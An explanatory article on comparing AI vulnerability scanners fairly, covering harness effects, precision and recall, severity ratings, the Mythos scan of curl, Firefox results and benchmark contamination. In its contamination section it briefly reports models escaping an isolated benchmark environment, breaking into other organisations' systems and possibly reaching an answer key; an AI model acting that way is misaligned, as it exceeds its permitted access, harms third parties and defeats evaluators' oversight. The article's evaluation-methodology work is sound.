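# Fair comparison of AI vulnerability scanners: choosing targets, fixing the baseline and judging severity

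## What a scanner comparison measures and how it can mislead

An AI vulnerability scanner uses a large language model to search software for security flaws. It takes in source code and returns a list of suspected flaws, usually with an explanation and a severity rating for each. Older tools compare code with patterns that experts have written by hand, or feed a running program malformed input until it crashes. Language models can also detect when code does not do what its comments describe. Daniel Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) lists this ability among the differences from older tools. Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a file-transfer program that became the most discussed live target for these scanners after a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026.

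Scanner makers mostly compare scanners by counting the flaws each one finds, and these counts can mislead. Someone may have already searched the same code and removed the easy flaws. The model may have learned about the flaws from public reports in its training data. The scanners may have had different instructions, budgets or numbers of attempts. And the software's maintainers may decide that flaws reported as critical are minor.

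### From source code to report

A scanner consists of a model and a harness, the program that chooses what code the model reads, gives it tools, and checks and reports its findings. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the harness that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used on its own code. An agent (a model working in a loop with tools) first reads the repository and writes an overview of how the software builds, where outside data enters and which parts trust which. It also queues narrow tasks, each pairing one kind of attack with one part of the code. Around fifty agents work through the queue at once. Another agent, with a different prompt and no ability to report flaws of its own, tries to disprove each finding. The harness then merges findings that share a cause, further agents trace whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw, and a final agent writes the report in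 a fixed format.

Cloudflare first pointed an ordinary coding agent at a repository and asked it to find vulnerabilities. The agent produced findings but covered very little of the code. Cloudflare estimated that, on a repository of 100,000 lines, one session usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of the surface before the model's context window fills up.

A result therefore reflects both the model and the harness. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested four models with two prompts on the same frozen copy of a production codebase. The short prompt was just a request to find security vulnerabilities in a file. The longer one added a table of vulnerability categories and guidance on avoiding false alarms. With the longer prompt, GLM-5.1's average rose from 30.5 to 71.5 vulnerabilities per run, as confirmed by the study's own review. GPT-5.5's rose only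 from 80 to 86.5, and Composer-2.5 overtook it, rising from 72.5 to 91.5. Each setting had only two runs, and a model's yield could shift by a third between runs, so Composer's lead over GPT may be luck. GLM's gain is much harder to attribute to luck, and anyone who had tested it with only the short prompt would have badly underrated it.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and severity

A bug is any defect in a program. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability, roughly, as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality (read secrets), integrity (alter data) or availability (stop a service). Under the same rules, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

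The line between a bug and a vulnerability is less firm than the definition suggests. For Galea Curmi and Wilde, a crash that an attacker's input can trigger is a vulnerability, while the same crash caused by a malformed internal configuration file is just a bug. But curl's maintainers will probably not treat a crash as a security problem if a malicious server can cause it but do nothing worse. Such a server can already cause similar trouble by stalling, and applications ought to cope with crashes. The maintainers fix the bug either way, but a scanner that reported ten such crashes would be credited with ten vulnerabilities under Galea Curmi and Wilde's definition and perhaps none under curl's.

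A finding is one flaw as the scanner reports it, before anyone has judged it. A confirmed vulnerability is a finding that a named judge (a maintainer, an outside firm or the author of a benchmark) accepts as a security flaw. Triage is the work of sorting findings into real and false, new and old, important and trivial. The word "confirmed" means little unless the judge is named. The Mythos report on curl applied it to findings that nobody outside the scan had yet examined, which Stenberg found "a little amusing".

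Many confirmed vulnerabilities receive a CVE, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program assign these identifiers, and the assigning organisation is often the software's own supplier, as with curl. If a supplier determines that a vulnerability exists, other assigning organisations should agree under the programme's rules. A CVE therefore shows that a responsible party accepted the flaw as real, but not that the flaw is serious.

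The usual scale for severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* lists the ratings for the current version: 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. According to the database's guidance, CVSS does not measure risk. The base score covers a flaw's innate characteristics but not the setting in which the software is used.

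curl's maintainers use the four words and refuse the numbers. The CVSS calculator, as Stenberg explained in *CVSS is dead to us*, tends to give a network program a high score and takes no account of whether a flaw affects only a few users or an unusual platform. He gave CVE-2024-11053 as an example of what can happen when somebody else fills in the missing number. The curl security team had rated this flaw low. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which adds scores to CVE records that lack them, gave it 9.1, critical. Stenberg objected and proposed 5.3, and within ninety minutes CISA had changed the score to 3.4. No AI was involved. Two sets of people had rated one flaw at opposite ends of the scale, and the ones who knew the code had rated it lower.

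Like CISA, language models often rate code without knowing how people deploy it. Severity inflation means rating a finding as more serious than a better-placed judge later does. Galea Curmi and Wilde found from maintainers' feedback that their models typically overstated severity, and noted that a model inflates its rating when it cannot see the other defences around a flaw. Of 27 Mythos findings that had received CVEs, the model overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one, according to figures from the software supply chain company Echo, which Help Net Security reported in *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. A comparison that counts only "critical and high" findings can therefore favour the scanner that overstates severity the most.

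### Precision, recall and the F score

Suppose the testers have a complete list of the flaws in some code, an answer key. Every finding that matches the list is a true positive (TP). A finding that matches nothing real is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and a flaw that the scanner failed to report is a false negative (FN). Two measures follow:

Precision: P = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall: R = TP / (TP + FN)

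Precision is the share of a scanner's findings that are correct. Recall is the share of the known flaws that it found. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested two general coding agents on 110 known flaws in C and C++ projects. OpenAI's Codex found 66 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 65, a recall of 60% and 59%. But Codex raised 163 warnings and Claude Code raised 244, so their precision was 40% and 27%. Comparing only the number of flaws found would hide the 81 extra warnings that someone using Claude Code would have to read.

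To rank scanners on one number, testers combine the two measures in an F score:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

This is a weighted harmonic mean in which recall has β² times the weight of precision. With β = 1 the two count equally, and the result is the common F1 score, which favours a scanner that does reasonably well on both. A larger β favours the scanner that misses less, even if it raises more false alarms. Pellew and Raza (2026), in *RealVuln*, recommended β = 3, so that recall weighs nine times as much, and illustrated it with two imaginary scanners. Worked out for three values of β, their scores are:

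| Imaginary scanner | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports freely | 30% | 90% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Reports cautiously | 90% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The cautious scanner wins on F1 and loses on the other two because the scores give different weights to missed flaws and false alarms. Pellew and Raza argue that one missed flaw can lead to a breach, while a false alarm takes up an analyst's time. The payments company Block takes a less one-sided view in *Proof, Not Promises*, which says that a scanner that catches real bugs but floods its users with worthless reports may be worse in practice than one that reports less. Either view can be reasonable, depending on the user, and the choice between them can change which scanner ranks first. In Pellew and Raza's own test, the scanner that their company sells came first on F3, and an Anthropic model, Claude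 Sonnet 4.6, came first on F1.

The test set can also make a measure meaningless. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) used only functions that contained a vulnerability, so false positives were impossible and precision had to be 100%, as the paper acknowledges. A program that answered "vulnerable" every time would score perfectly on every measure with such a test set.

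### Why live software yields no recall

Recall is the share of all the vulnerabilities in a program that a scanner finds, so calculating it requires knowing how many the scanner missed. Nobody knows that number for software in actual use, because the purpose of the scan is to find flaws that are still unknown. A scanner that reports five real vulnerabilities may have found all of them or five out of five hundred.

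Li and colleagues therefore stopped reporting recall when they moved from known flaws to 24 live projects, and instead gave the number of warnings and the share of false ones in a sample. Galea Curmi and Wilde likewise reported what share of each model's findings failed review or remained unresolved. They also pooled the results of all 24 combinations of model and harness, which together found 265 vulnerabilities. The best combination found 160 of these in two runs, or 60.4%. That figure is at most an upper limit on recall, because the 265 exclude any flaw that every model missed. The study's full set of confirmed defects, which covers both bugs and vulnerabilities, includes 65 that none of those runs found.

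### Two equal scanners, two different counts

Prior scrutiny, meaning earlier searches of the same code by people or tools, distorts counts even when every finding is real and every severity rating is fair. In an invented example, a program contains 200 vulnerabilities, 100 easy to find and 100 hard. Scanners A and B are equally good, and each finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones at random. A goes first and finds 80 easy and 10 hard vulnerabilities, 90 in all. After the maintainers fix them, B searches for the remaining 20 easy and 90 hard ones and finds 16 and 9, or 25 in all.

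A has found more than three times as many flaws as B, even though the two scanners are equally good. An answer key would not fix the comparison, because B's recall is also lower. A found 90 of 200 flaws (45%), while B found 25 of the remaining 110 (23%). A's search removed the easy flaws and left B with harder ones. If B also had the same blind spots as A, instead of missing flaws at random, it could have found nothing.

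It would also be wrong to conclude that B is the better scanner. B's maker could truthfully advertise 25 vulnerabilities that A had missed, but A would have found about as many if it had run after B. The figure of 25 measures what a second scan added. To learn which scanner is better, a tester has to run both on a frozen copy of the original code, where each would find 90. A fixed baseline is a reference result obtained on unchanging code under stated conditions. Live projects seldom offer one because their maintainers fix flaws as reports arrive. Stenberg made the same point about curl when he wrote that the first AI tools "had many more and easier bugs to find".

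Scanners tested on the same frozen code can still differ in how many times they are run and which model they use. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, an average run found between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two runs. A second run therefore raised the count by between a tenth and nearly a half, and a company that runs its own product twice and a rival's once gives its product that advantage. An older model can also make a good design look worse, so Li and colleagues ran each specialised AI tool with both the model its inventors had used and the newer GPT-5.4.

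### Live code or a benchmark

Measuring recall requires a benchmark, which is a fixed set of code with an answer key. Tests on a benchmark can be repeated exactly, and it can include harmless code that looks dangerous, to test for false alarms. The weakness of benchmarks is contamination, a model's exposure to the answers during training or during the test. CVE records, fixes and discussions of them are public, and models are trained on public text. Block thinks the training data of every modern language model probably includes the older public benchmarks. To limit exposure during the test, Block keeps the answer key out of the folder that the scanner reads, and Li and colleagues switched off internet search. Neither step removes what a model has already memorised, so the 60% recall on known flaws may partly reflect memorisation.

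Benchmarks can also differ from ordinary software. *RealVuln* consists of 26 deliberately vulnerable teaching and competition programs, with 676 labelled vulnerabilities in total. When flaws are that dense, a scanner's correct reports easily outnumber its false alarms. On well-maintained code, the same scanner might raise as many false alarms but find very few real vulnerabilities, so its precision would fall even though its ability had not changed.

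Testing on live code shows how a scanner performs on software that people depend on, and the maintainers can say whether a finding matters. If nobody had published a flaw, the model cannot have seen a published description of it in training. However, a live test cannot show how many flaws the scanner missed.

Testers have tried several ways to reduce the chance that a model recalls a flaw from its training data instead of finding it. They can choose code newer than the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data is said to contain little or nothing. Li and colleagues scanned 24 live projects, 21 of them in versions later than the reported cutoffs of the two newest models, but most of the code in a long-lived project is older than its latest version. Galea Curmi and Wilde used public code whose flaws were still unpublished, so the model could not recall a published report,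 though it may have known the code. Testers can also plant vulnerabilities whose existence and location only they know. These work as an unpublished answer key if they are as hard to find as the flaws programmers leave by accident.

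## Anthropic's Mythos on curl, May 2026: testing on heavily searched code

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had found in its Firefox browser. In another early test, curl's maintainers received a list of five reported vulnerabilities and accepted one. The model was nearly the same in both tests, so most of the difference must come from something else.

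### The scan and its five findings

Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that he signed a contract for access, waited for weeks, and then let somebody who already had the model run the scan for him. The advisory for the one accepted flaw, curl's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026), names the reporter as Andrew Nesbitt, "powered by Mythos". Stenberg therefore chose neither the prompts nor the harness, and in his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 3 July 2026 he said he could not share details of either. Ankur Sethi, commenting on the post, was willing to bet that the results would have been radically different if Stenberg had run the scan himself.

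The scan took place on 6 May and covered 178,000 lines of C code. Stenberg published the full report, *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06* (2026), in July, and its work log shows that the model searched some of those lines much more closely than others. In its opening plan, the model rated new flaws in the busiest parts of curl as "unlikely" and gave priority to recent changes, obscure protocols and error handling. It later examined the main web and encryption code and found no vulnerabilities there. In this first phase it read about 64,000 lines one by one, roughly a third of the total, and searched the whole library for suspicious patterns. It found no memory-safety flaws, such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory the program has already released.

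The five findings came from the next two phases. The model sorted curl's 188 published CVEs into eight recurring kinds of mistake and looked for the same mistakes in code that the original fixes had not touched. This produced three findings, and extending the method produced two more. Prior scrutiny had removed flaws from curl but also left a public record that could guide the scanner.

Before listing a finding, the model had to show that outside data reached the flaw, that no earlier check stopped it and that a normal build of curl included the code. Its instructions for this step were headed "no false positives". curl's security team then spent some hours on the five findings and judged three to be false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. The team considered the fourth a bug but not a vulnerability. The fifth became CVE-2026-8286, a flaw that let curl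 reuse an open connection for a new transfer that required different encryption settings. The flaw had been in the code since version 7.30.0, and the curl project rated its severity low.

The model had ranked the findings differently, rating this flaw low to medium and putting it last of the five in its suggested order of disclosure. It rated two others medium, and the maintainers accepted neither as a vulnerability. It had also reproduced two of the rejected findings in running code, but had checked the accepted one only by reading the source. A working demonstration shows that a program behaves as described, but the maintainers may still regard the behaviour as intended or harmless. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-8286* (2026) lists a CVSS score of 8.1, high, for the accepted flaw, but gives it low priority because curl rates it low.

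The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, and Stenberg found "barely any false positives" among them. He later said the whole report had 35 findings. The scan's result can therefore be given as 35 findings, five vulnerabilities labelled as confirmed in the model's report, or one vulnerability confirmed by curl's maintainers. The maintainers' verdicts put its precision on vulnerabilities at one in five, but five findings are far too few to estimate a rate.

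### What earlier searches had removed

curl had been through most of the tests that a C program can undergo. For years its developers had tested it with malformed input, a method called fuzzing, and they had used the commercial analyser Coverity for more than a decade. Outside firms had audited it, including Trail of Bits, whose work appears in López, Michaels and Płatek's *cURL Security Assessment* (2022).

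In the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, the maintainers had already made between 200 and 300 fixes prompted by AI tools, chiefly AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security. Stenberg thought that probably a dozen or more of the findings had become CVEs. AISLE (2026), one of the companies involved, credits itself with 24 code changes and five CVEs from before early 2026. Curl 8.20.0, released a week before the scan, fixed eight more vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026).

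Two of the companies then used the Mythos result to advertise their products. *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test* (Walker, 2026) compares the single vulnerability from Mythos with nearly 170 fixes that followed a researcher's scans with ZeroPath and other tools in 2025. Those fixes were for issues of every kind, so the matching figure for Mythos is the vulnerability plus the twenty or so bugs. Even that comparison is unfair, because Mythos searched the code after the maintainers had made those fixes.

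AISLE called Mythos's low count "an interesting measurement" of AISLE's own performance, presumably because so little was left to find. It also took the count as further confirmation that success in security does not depend on a single frontier model. The first interpretation weakens the second, because the more flaws AISLE had already removed, the less the low count shows about Mythos's ability.

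### Was the excitement mainly marketing?

Stenberg concluded that the "big hype" around Mythos was primarily marketing. He saw no evidence that this setup found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had. Yet in the same post he called it "only natural" that the earlier tools had led to more fixes, since they had easier bugs to find.

Part of his conclusion still holds despite that remark. He had seen no evidence that Mythos was better, and the scan did not supply any. But the lower count is not enough by itself to conclude that the model is not much better. Mythos had one scan, after the other tools had already been used, while the earlier total came from several products over most of a year. Even a better scanner might have produced a shorter list under those conditions.

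So many tools had already searched the code that a long list of flaws from Mythos would have been strong evidence in its favour. A short list counts against it only to the extent that there were still flaws to find. Stenberg also acknowledged that this was one repository and that the model might be much better on others.

### Was curl nearly exhausted?

Many security professionals thought that curl had little left to find, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*. The number of earlier searches supports this view, and so do the defences that curl's developers have built to prevent whole kinds of error. Buffers have a maximum size, for instance, and the functions that read numbers reject any above a stated limit. The Mythos report gave these defences as a reason for finding no memory-safety flaws. Where such a defence works, even a perfect scanner would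 find no errors of that kind. Serious flaws had also become rare in curl, whose last high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023.

Other people replied that a model with Mythos's reputation should have found what weaker tools had missed. Anthropic had claimed to have found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across many programs, and one commenter thought it "highly improbable" that the scan had found the only one left in curl. Erik Cabetas of Include Security told SecurityWeek that several organisations with access to Mythos had reported results similar to curl's, but he gave no names or figures. If he was right, curl's unusual quality could not fully explain the scan's result.

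Later in May, Stenberg responded in *The pressure* (2026) to people who kept telling him how scrutinised curl was. "Perhaps that's true," he wrote, crediting decades of steady work. But he insisted that curl still had security problems, because it has hundreds of thousands of lines of C and supports many protocols and operating systems. Halfway through the release cycle, twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were already waiting for publication.

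Stenberg's announcement of curl 8.21.0 on 24 June listed eighteen vulnerabilities, a record for one release. Four were rated medium and fourteen, including the Mythos finding, were rated low. All eighteen appear in curl's list of vulnerabilities in version 8.20.0, so they were in the code before the Mythos scan. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN678* (2026), a French security bulletin, reprints many of the advisories with their dates. curl received reports of ten of the other seventeen between 8 and 22 May, within sixteen days of the scan. The reporters included AISLE, Tencent, Microsoft and several individuals.

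curl was therefore not close to exhausted, at least for flaws of low and medium severity. Some of the ten were also in areas that the model had examined. Two were memory-safety flaws, a kind of which the scan had found none. Another involved a cookie rule that fails when a web address ends in a dot. The model had put trailing dots on its list of things to check, and had recorded the area as clean.

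These later reports give a partial list of what the scan could have found. Mythos found one of at least eighteen vulnerabilities in the code, so its recall was at most 1/18, or about 6%. This is a demanding standard, because it compares one scan with whatever a large number of people happened to find over several weeks. Some of them were searching because of Stenberg's post, which, according to AISLE, "unleashed a wave of research". AISLE found six of the eighteen, but its count can't be fairly compared with Mythos's, because AISLE had worked on curl since the previous autumn and nobody has published how much searching went into the six. One of the six had been in curl for 25 years, so AISLE's earlier scans had missed it, as Mythos had. None of the earlier tools had led to a fix for the flaw that Mythos found.

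A closer comparison came in early June, when an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using its models. Stenberg reported in *Daniel's week* of 12 June that this produced 22 issues, one of which the maintainers treated as a confirmed vulnerability. Mythos's 35 findings had also yielded one confirmed vulnerability. The conditions were not equal, because other people had reported many flaws in the month between, but one new vulnerability may have been a normal result of a single pass over curl at that time.

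New vulnerabilities kept turning up in curl after the Mythos scan. Stenberg expects the median age of newly reported vulnerabilities to fall substantially when few remain, because the old ones will be gone. In the 26 June issue, he wrote that curl's median was still over six years. By October, Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0* counted 239 published vulnerabilities, 51 more than at the time of the Mythos scan. The new ones include some that AISLE found in August, after newer Mythos and Codex Security scans had found nothing.

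The later evidence supports Stenberg's scepticism better than the evidence he had in May. It rules out the explanation that almost nothing was left, and shows that this scan missed most of what others could find. It does not show whether the model, the instructions or the amount of searching caused the misses, because nobody published a scan of the same commit by another model with the same harness and budget.

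### Firefox: 22 vulnerabilities, then 271

Firefox appears to offer a direct comparison between two models. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reported 22 security-sensitive bugs fixed in Firefox 148 after scans with Claude Opus 4.6, and 271 vulnerabilities fixed two releases later, in Firefox 150, after the first evaluation of Mythos Preview. Prior scrutiny cannot explain this twelvefold increase, because Opus scanned the code first and had the easier flaws to find.

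But much else had changed. For Firefox 148, Anthropic did the searching and sent its reports to Mozilla. The work took about two weeks, covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and produced 112 reports, according to Particle.news' *Mozilla Fixes 22 AI-Discovered Firefox Vulnerabilities, 14 Rated High, in Version 148*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how its engineers then built their own harness on top of their existing fuzzing systems. The model could test a suspected flaw by writing a test case and running it against Firefox, so the harness could discard flaws that did not reproduce.

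The engineers started small, using Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code. They watched the model work and adjusted the prompts. Then they ran many jobs in parallel, each assigned to one file, and added steps for removing duplicates, triage and shipping fixes. When Mythos Preview arrived, they could put it straight into a system they had already tuned. Mozilla was counting fixes, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. A smaller team with the same findings might have fixed far fewer by the release date.

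| | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early Claude Mythos Preview |
| Who ran the search | Anthropic | Mozilla |
| Mozilla's own harness | Not yet built | Built, and tuned with Opus 4.6 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 22 | 271 |
| Rated high by Mozilla | 14 | 180 |
| How Mozilla assigned CVEs | 22 separate CVEs | Grouped with other internal finds under three CVEs |

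The last row shows that the choice of unit could reverse the result. Mozilla gives outside reports their own CVEs but groups the flaws it finds itself, so counting only CVEs would give 22 for Opus and at most three for Mythos.

To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, we would need to know how many vulnerabilities Opus 4.6 finds in Mozilla's finished system with the same amount of searching, which Mozilla has not published. Mozilla wrote that Opus had found an "impressive amount" in the new harness, and its April figures give some indication of how other models did. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month. Mythos found 271 that were fixed in Firefox 150, and outside reporters found 41. Of the remaining 111, roughly a third were Mythos finds fixed in other releases, a third were found by other models in the same system, and a third were found by older methods such as fuzzing.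 Mythos therefore found about 308 of the fixed bugs, and the other models found about 37.

That eightfold difference within one system does not measure how much better Mythos is, because Mozilla may have run Mythos far more than the others once it had access, and Mythos would then have been credited with some flaws that Opus could also have found. Mozilla's engineers did see an improvement from changing the model. In their experience, a better model finds more potential bugs, writes better test cases and explains the flaws more clearly. Their opinion deserves weight because they ran the system with both models, although they gave no measurements. The Firefox result is good evidence that Mythos can find hundreds of vulnerabilities in a program that specialists have attacked for years, when people who know the code guide the search. The twelvefold figure, however, reflects the combined effect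 of the new model, the new harness and the larger effort.

### Setting 271 beside 1

Firefox was also a hardened target. Mozilla has a team that attacks the browser daily, and the published sample of Mythos's finds includes bugs that were 15 and 20 years old. But serious AI scanning of Firefox began only in early 2026, because Mozilla's experiments with older models such as GPT-4 had raised too many false alarms to be practical. By May, curl had been through most of a year of such scanning. Firefox is also much larger than curl and has to run code from any website a user visits.

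Mozilla and curl's maintainers also applied different standards. Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity when a test produces certain memory errors, assuming, usually without checking, that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. Its 271 Firefox finds include eleven low-severity bugs, a category that covers crashes with no further consequences. curl's maintainers would probably not count such crashes as vulnerabilities. No one has rated the Firefox finds by curl's rules, so it is unclear how much lower the count would be.

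The two projects agree on the nature of the flaws. Stenberg had not seen an AI tool report a new kind of vulnerability in curl, only new instances of familiar mistakes. Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, and no kind of vulnerability that humans can find but Mythos cannot. Mozilla's logs also recorded many attempts by the model to escape the sandbox by a route that researchers had used before. All of them failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser. Failed attempts like these do not add to a scanner's count of vulnerabilities.

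## Public code against private code: has the model seen the answers?

The Mythos scan of curl could fairly use the project's published CVEs as a guide, because the goal was to find new flaws. But most scanner benchmarks consist of old flaws, so the published CVEs contain the answers. A model trained on an advisory may name the right function from memory and score the same as if it had analysed the code.

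### How answers reach a model

An open-source project's history keeps both the vulnerable code and its fix, and the advisory and discussions are public too. Later copies of the repository contain the repaired code, so a model may have learned the correct version of a function that a benchmark presents with the flaw. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, for the fixes from six bug-fixing benchmarks and found between 62% and 79% of them, depending on the benchmark.

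*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination routes by the precaution each one defeats. Keeping a benchmark private stops a model from learning its questions and answers directly, but if the flaws came from public advisories, the model may have read those too. Most benchmarks of known vulnerabilities have this problem, including EVMbench, which tests scanners on smart contracts. Even a new flaw may follow a pattern so familiar that the model recognises it without working through the code. Whether that counts as contamination depends on the claim being tested. It does not if the claim is that the scanner finds familiar mistakes in new places.

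An agent can also find the answer during the test. If the tester gives it a complete repository, the version history may contain the later fix. With internet access, it can look up the advisory or the benchmark itself. Cutting the connection usually prevents this, but in July 2026 models taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into other organisations' systems. Accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. Angulo and colleagues conclude that testers have to check every run for this kind of contamination, because a benchmark's author cannot vouch for a test someone else carries out.

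### Five models on public and private flaws

*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, by Dozono, Engesser and colleagues at the software engineering conference ASE 2025, compared how well five models detected published and unpublished vulnerabilities. The public set was 100 vulnerabilities with CVEs from CWE-Bench-Java, each from a different open-source project. The private set was 35 vulnerabilities from Teamscale, a commercial code-quality tool with 1.7 million lines of code. Security experts had validated all 35, and Teamscale's maker, CQSE, had fixed them without publishing CVEs. CQSE employs some of the paper's authors.

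The task was easier than a real scan. For each flaw, the researchers gave the model the vulnerable version of every file that the fix later changed. The model had to list the vulnerabilities it found and name the methods (Java's word for functions) involved in each. It received credit if any listed vulnerability included at least one method that the fix changed. Every other entry counted as a false positive, even if it was a real flaw that nobody had recorded.

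All five models did worse on the private code. Average precision fell from 56% to 34%, average recall fell from 67% to 45%, and F1 fell by about 20 points. The fall in precision was statistically significant for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives the F1 scores for this comparison and for a second one that split the public flaws by CVE year.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Public flaws (100) | Private flaws (35) | Public, CVE before 2023 (81) | Public, CVE from 2023 on (19) |
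|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Every model also had a lower F1 on the newer public flaws, but only GPT-4o and o3-mini showed a statistically significant fall on any measure. The researchers called the result inconclusive, and their choice of dates made a clear result unlikely. Eighteen of the 19 newer CVEs date from 2023, and the cutoffs of both Claude models fall in 2024, so those two models could have seen nearly all of the supposedly new flaws. The other three models have cutoffs that cover most of 2023.

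### Was the private system simply harder?

Contamination would produce lower scores on private code than on public code, but so would private code with flaws that are harder to find. Dozono and colleagues acknowledge that Teamscale's vulnerabilities may be unusually complex or its subject matter unusually difficult for a language model. Some details of the study support this explanation.

The public and private sets contain different kinds of flaw. The researchers sorted both sets into injection flaws and access-control flaws. All 46 public access-control flaws were path traversals, in which a file name can lead outside the folder a program is meant to use. CQSE had no such precise labels, so the 25 private access-control flaws are probably more varied. A path traversal has a recognisable form, but spotting a missing permission check requires knowing who should be allowed to do what. Access-control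 flaws made up 71% of the private set and 46% of the public one, and F1 fell by an average of 27 points on them, compared with 16 on injection flaws. GPT-4o lost 35 points on access control but did slightly better on the private injection flaws than on the public ones. This could be chance, since there were only ten private injection flaws, but memory of the public record should have helped with both kinds.

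Earlier checks may also have affected the results. CQSE's developers review each other's code and use static analysis tools, which may have caught simple mistakes before anyone recorded them as vulnerabilities. All 35 flaws also come from one system, Teamscale, so anything unusual about it affects the whole private set.

The study had no control to help separate the two explanations. A scanner that relies on hand-written patterns has no memory of advisories, so if its score had fallen just as far, difficulty would be the likelier cause. Without such a control, it is unknown how much of the 20-point drop comes from memory. Whichever explanation is right, the study gives a company good reason to doubt that a public benchmark score will carry over to its own code.

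CQSE has kept the private flaws off the internet because a published copy could end up in training data. It offers them to individual research groups on request.

### Comparing flaws from before and after the cutoff

Other researchers have compared older and newer flaws within public code, which avoids switching to a different kind of software. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) contains about 30,600 Java methods connected with 1,740 CVEs. For each model, it labels a sample "risky" if its CVE appeared by the model's knowledge cutoff and "clean" if it appeared later. In its test set of recent CVEs, 12% of the samples were risky for GPT-4o and 59% for Claude Sonnet 4. Ranking these two models on the whole set could therefore be unfair, because Claude Sonnet 4 could have seen most of the answers and GPT-4o only a few.

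If memorization were raising the scores, removing the risky samples should lower them. Instead, F1 rose for six of the eight models with published results. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 0.444 on all samples to 0.480 on the clean ones. Szolnoki and Antal write that the four strongest models all improved, but their table shows DeepSeek-v3 falling from 0.302 to 0.286. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the risky samples are harder. If so, memorization could have raised the scores on those samples and still left them below the scores on the clean ones.

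The results also rest on few samples, because the researchers limited each model to 200 to save money. If those had the same proportions as the full benchmark, Claude's clean portion contained about 80 methods, perhaps 14 of them vulnerable. A few lucky answers could account for the difference.

*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) goes further and concludes that contamination gave no measurable advantage. Its benchmark, CWE-Trace, has 834 samples from the Linux kernel, half of them vulnerable and half repaired. Of these, 628 date from 2024 or earlier and 206 from 2025. Eight models averaged 44.3% correct on the older samples and 44.7% on the newer ones.

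Guessing would have scored 50%. The average is lower because some models often failed to give a verdict, which counted as an error. DeepSeek-R1 called almost every sample vulnerable, and GPT-4.1-mini called almost every sample safe. Models that cannot tell faulty code from repaired code would score about the same on older and newer flaws whether or not they had seen the older ones in training, so the equal scores are weak evidence about contamination.

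The same study also tested exposure more directly by fine-tuning three models (training them further) on public vulnerability datasets. The models did not perform consistently better on CVEs listed in those datasets than on CVEs that were not. One reason was that entries with the same CVE number often contained different functions. In the LineVul dataset, the training portion contained none of the vulnerable functions for the eight CVEs the researchers checked.

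Zibaeirad and Vieira estimate that 84% of the nominally contaminated samples carried no usable information. Their figures support at most 49%, since the two faults in their calculation cover no more than 137 of 281 samples. But they are right that a CVE number in the training data does not prove that a model learned the flaw.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. In its main test, an agent receives the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. This measures the ability to reproduce a known flaw rather than to find one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the flaws disclosed before its knowledge cutoff and 12.5% of those disclosed later. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 9.7% and 5.6%. None of the four models compared showed a statistically significant difference between the earlier and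 later flaws.

However, there were so few later flaws that only a large difference would have been significant. Each of the four models was tested on 88 to 142 of them and succeeded on 4 to 11. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from a fall in success rate of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 8, so the test could have missed a halving of the rate.

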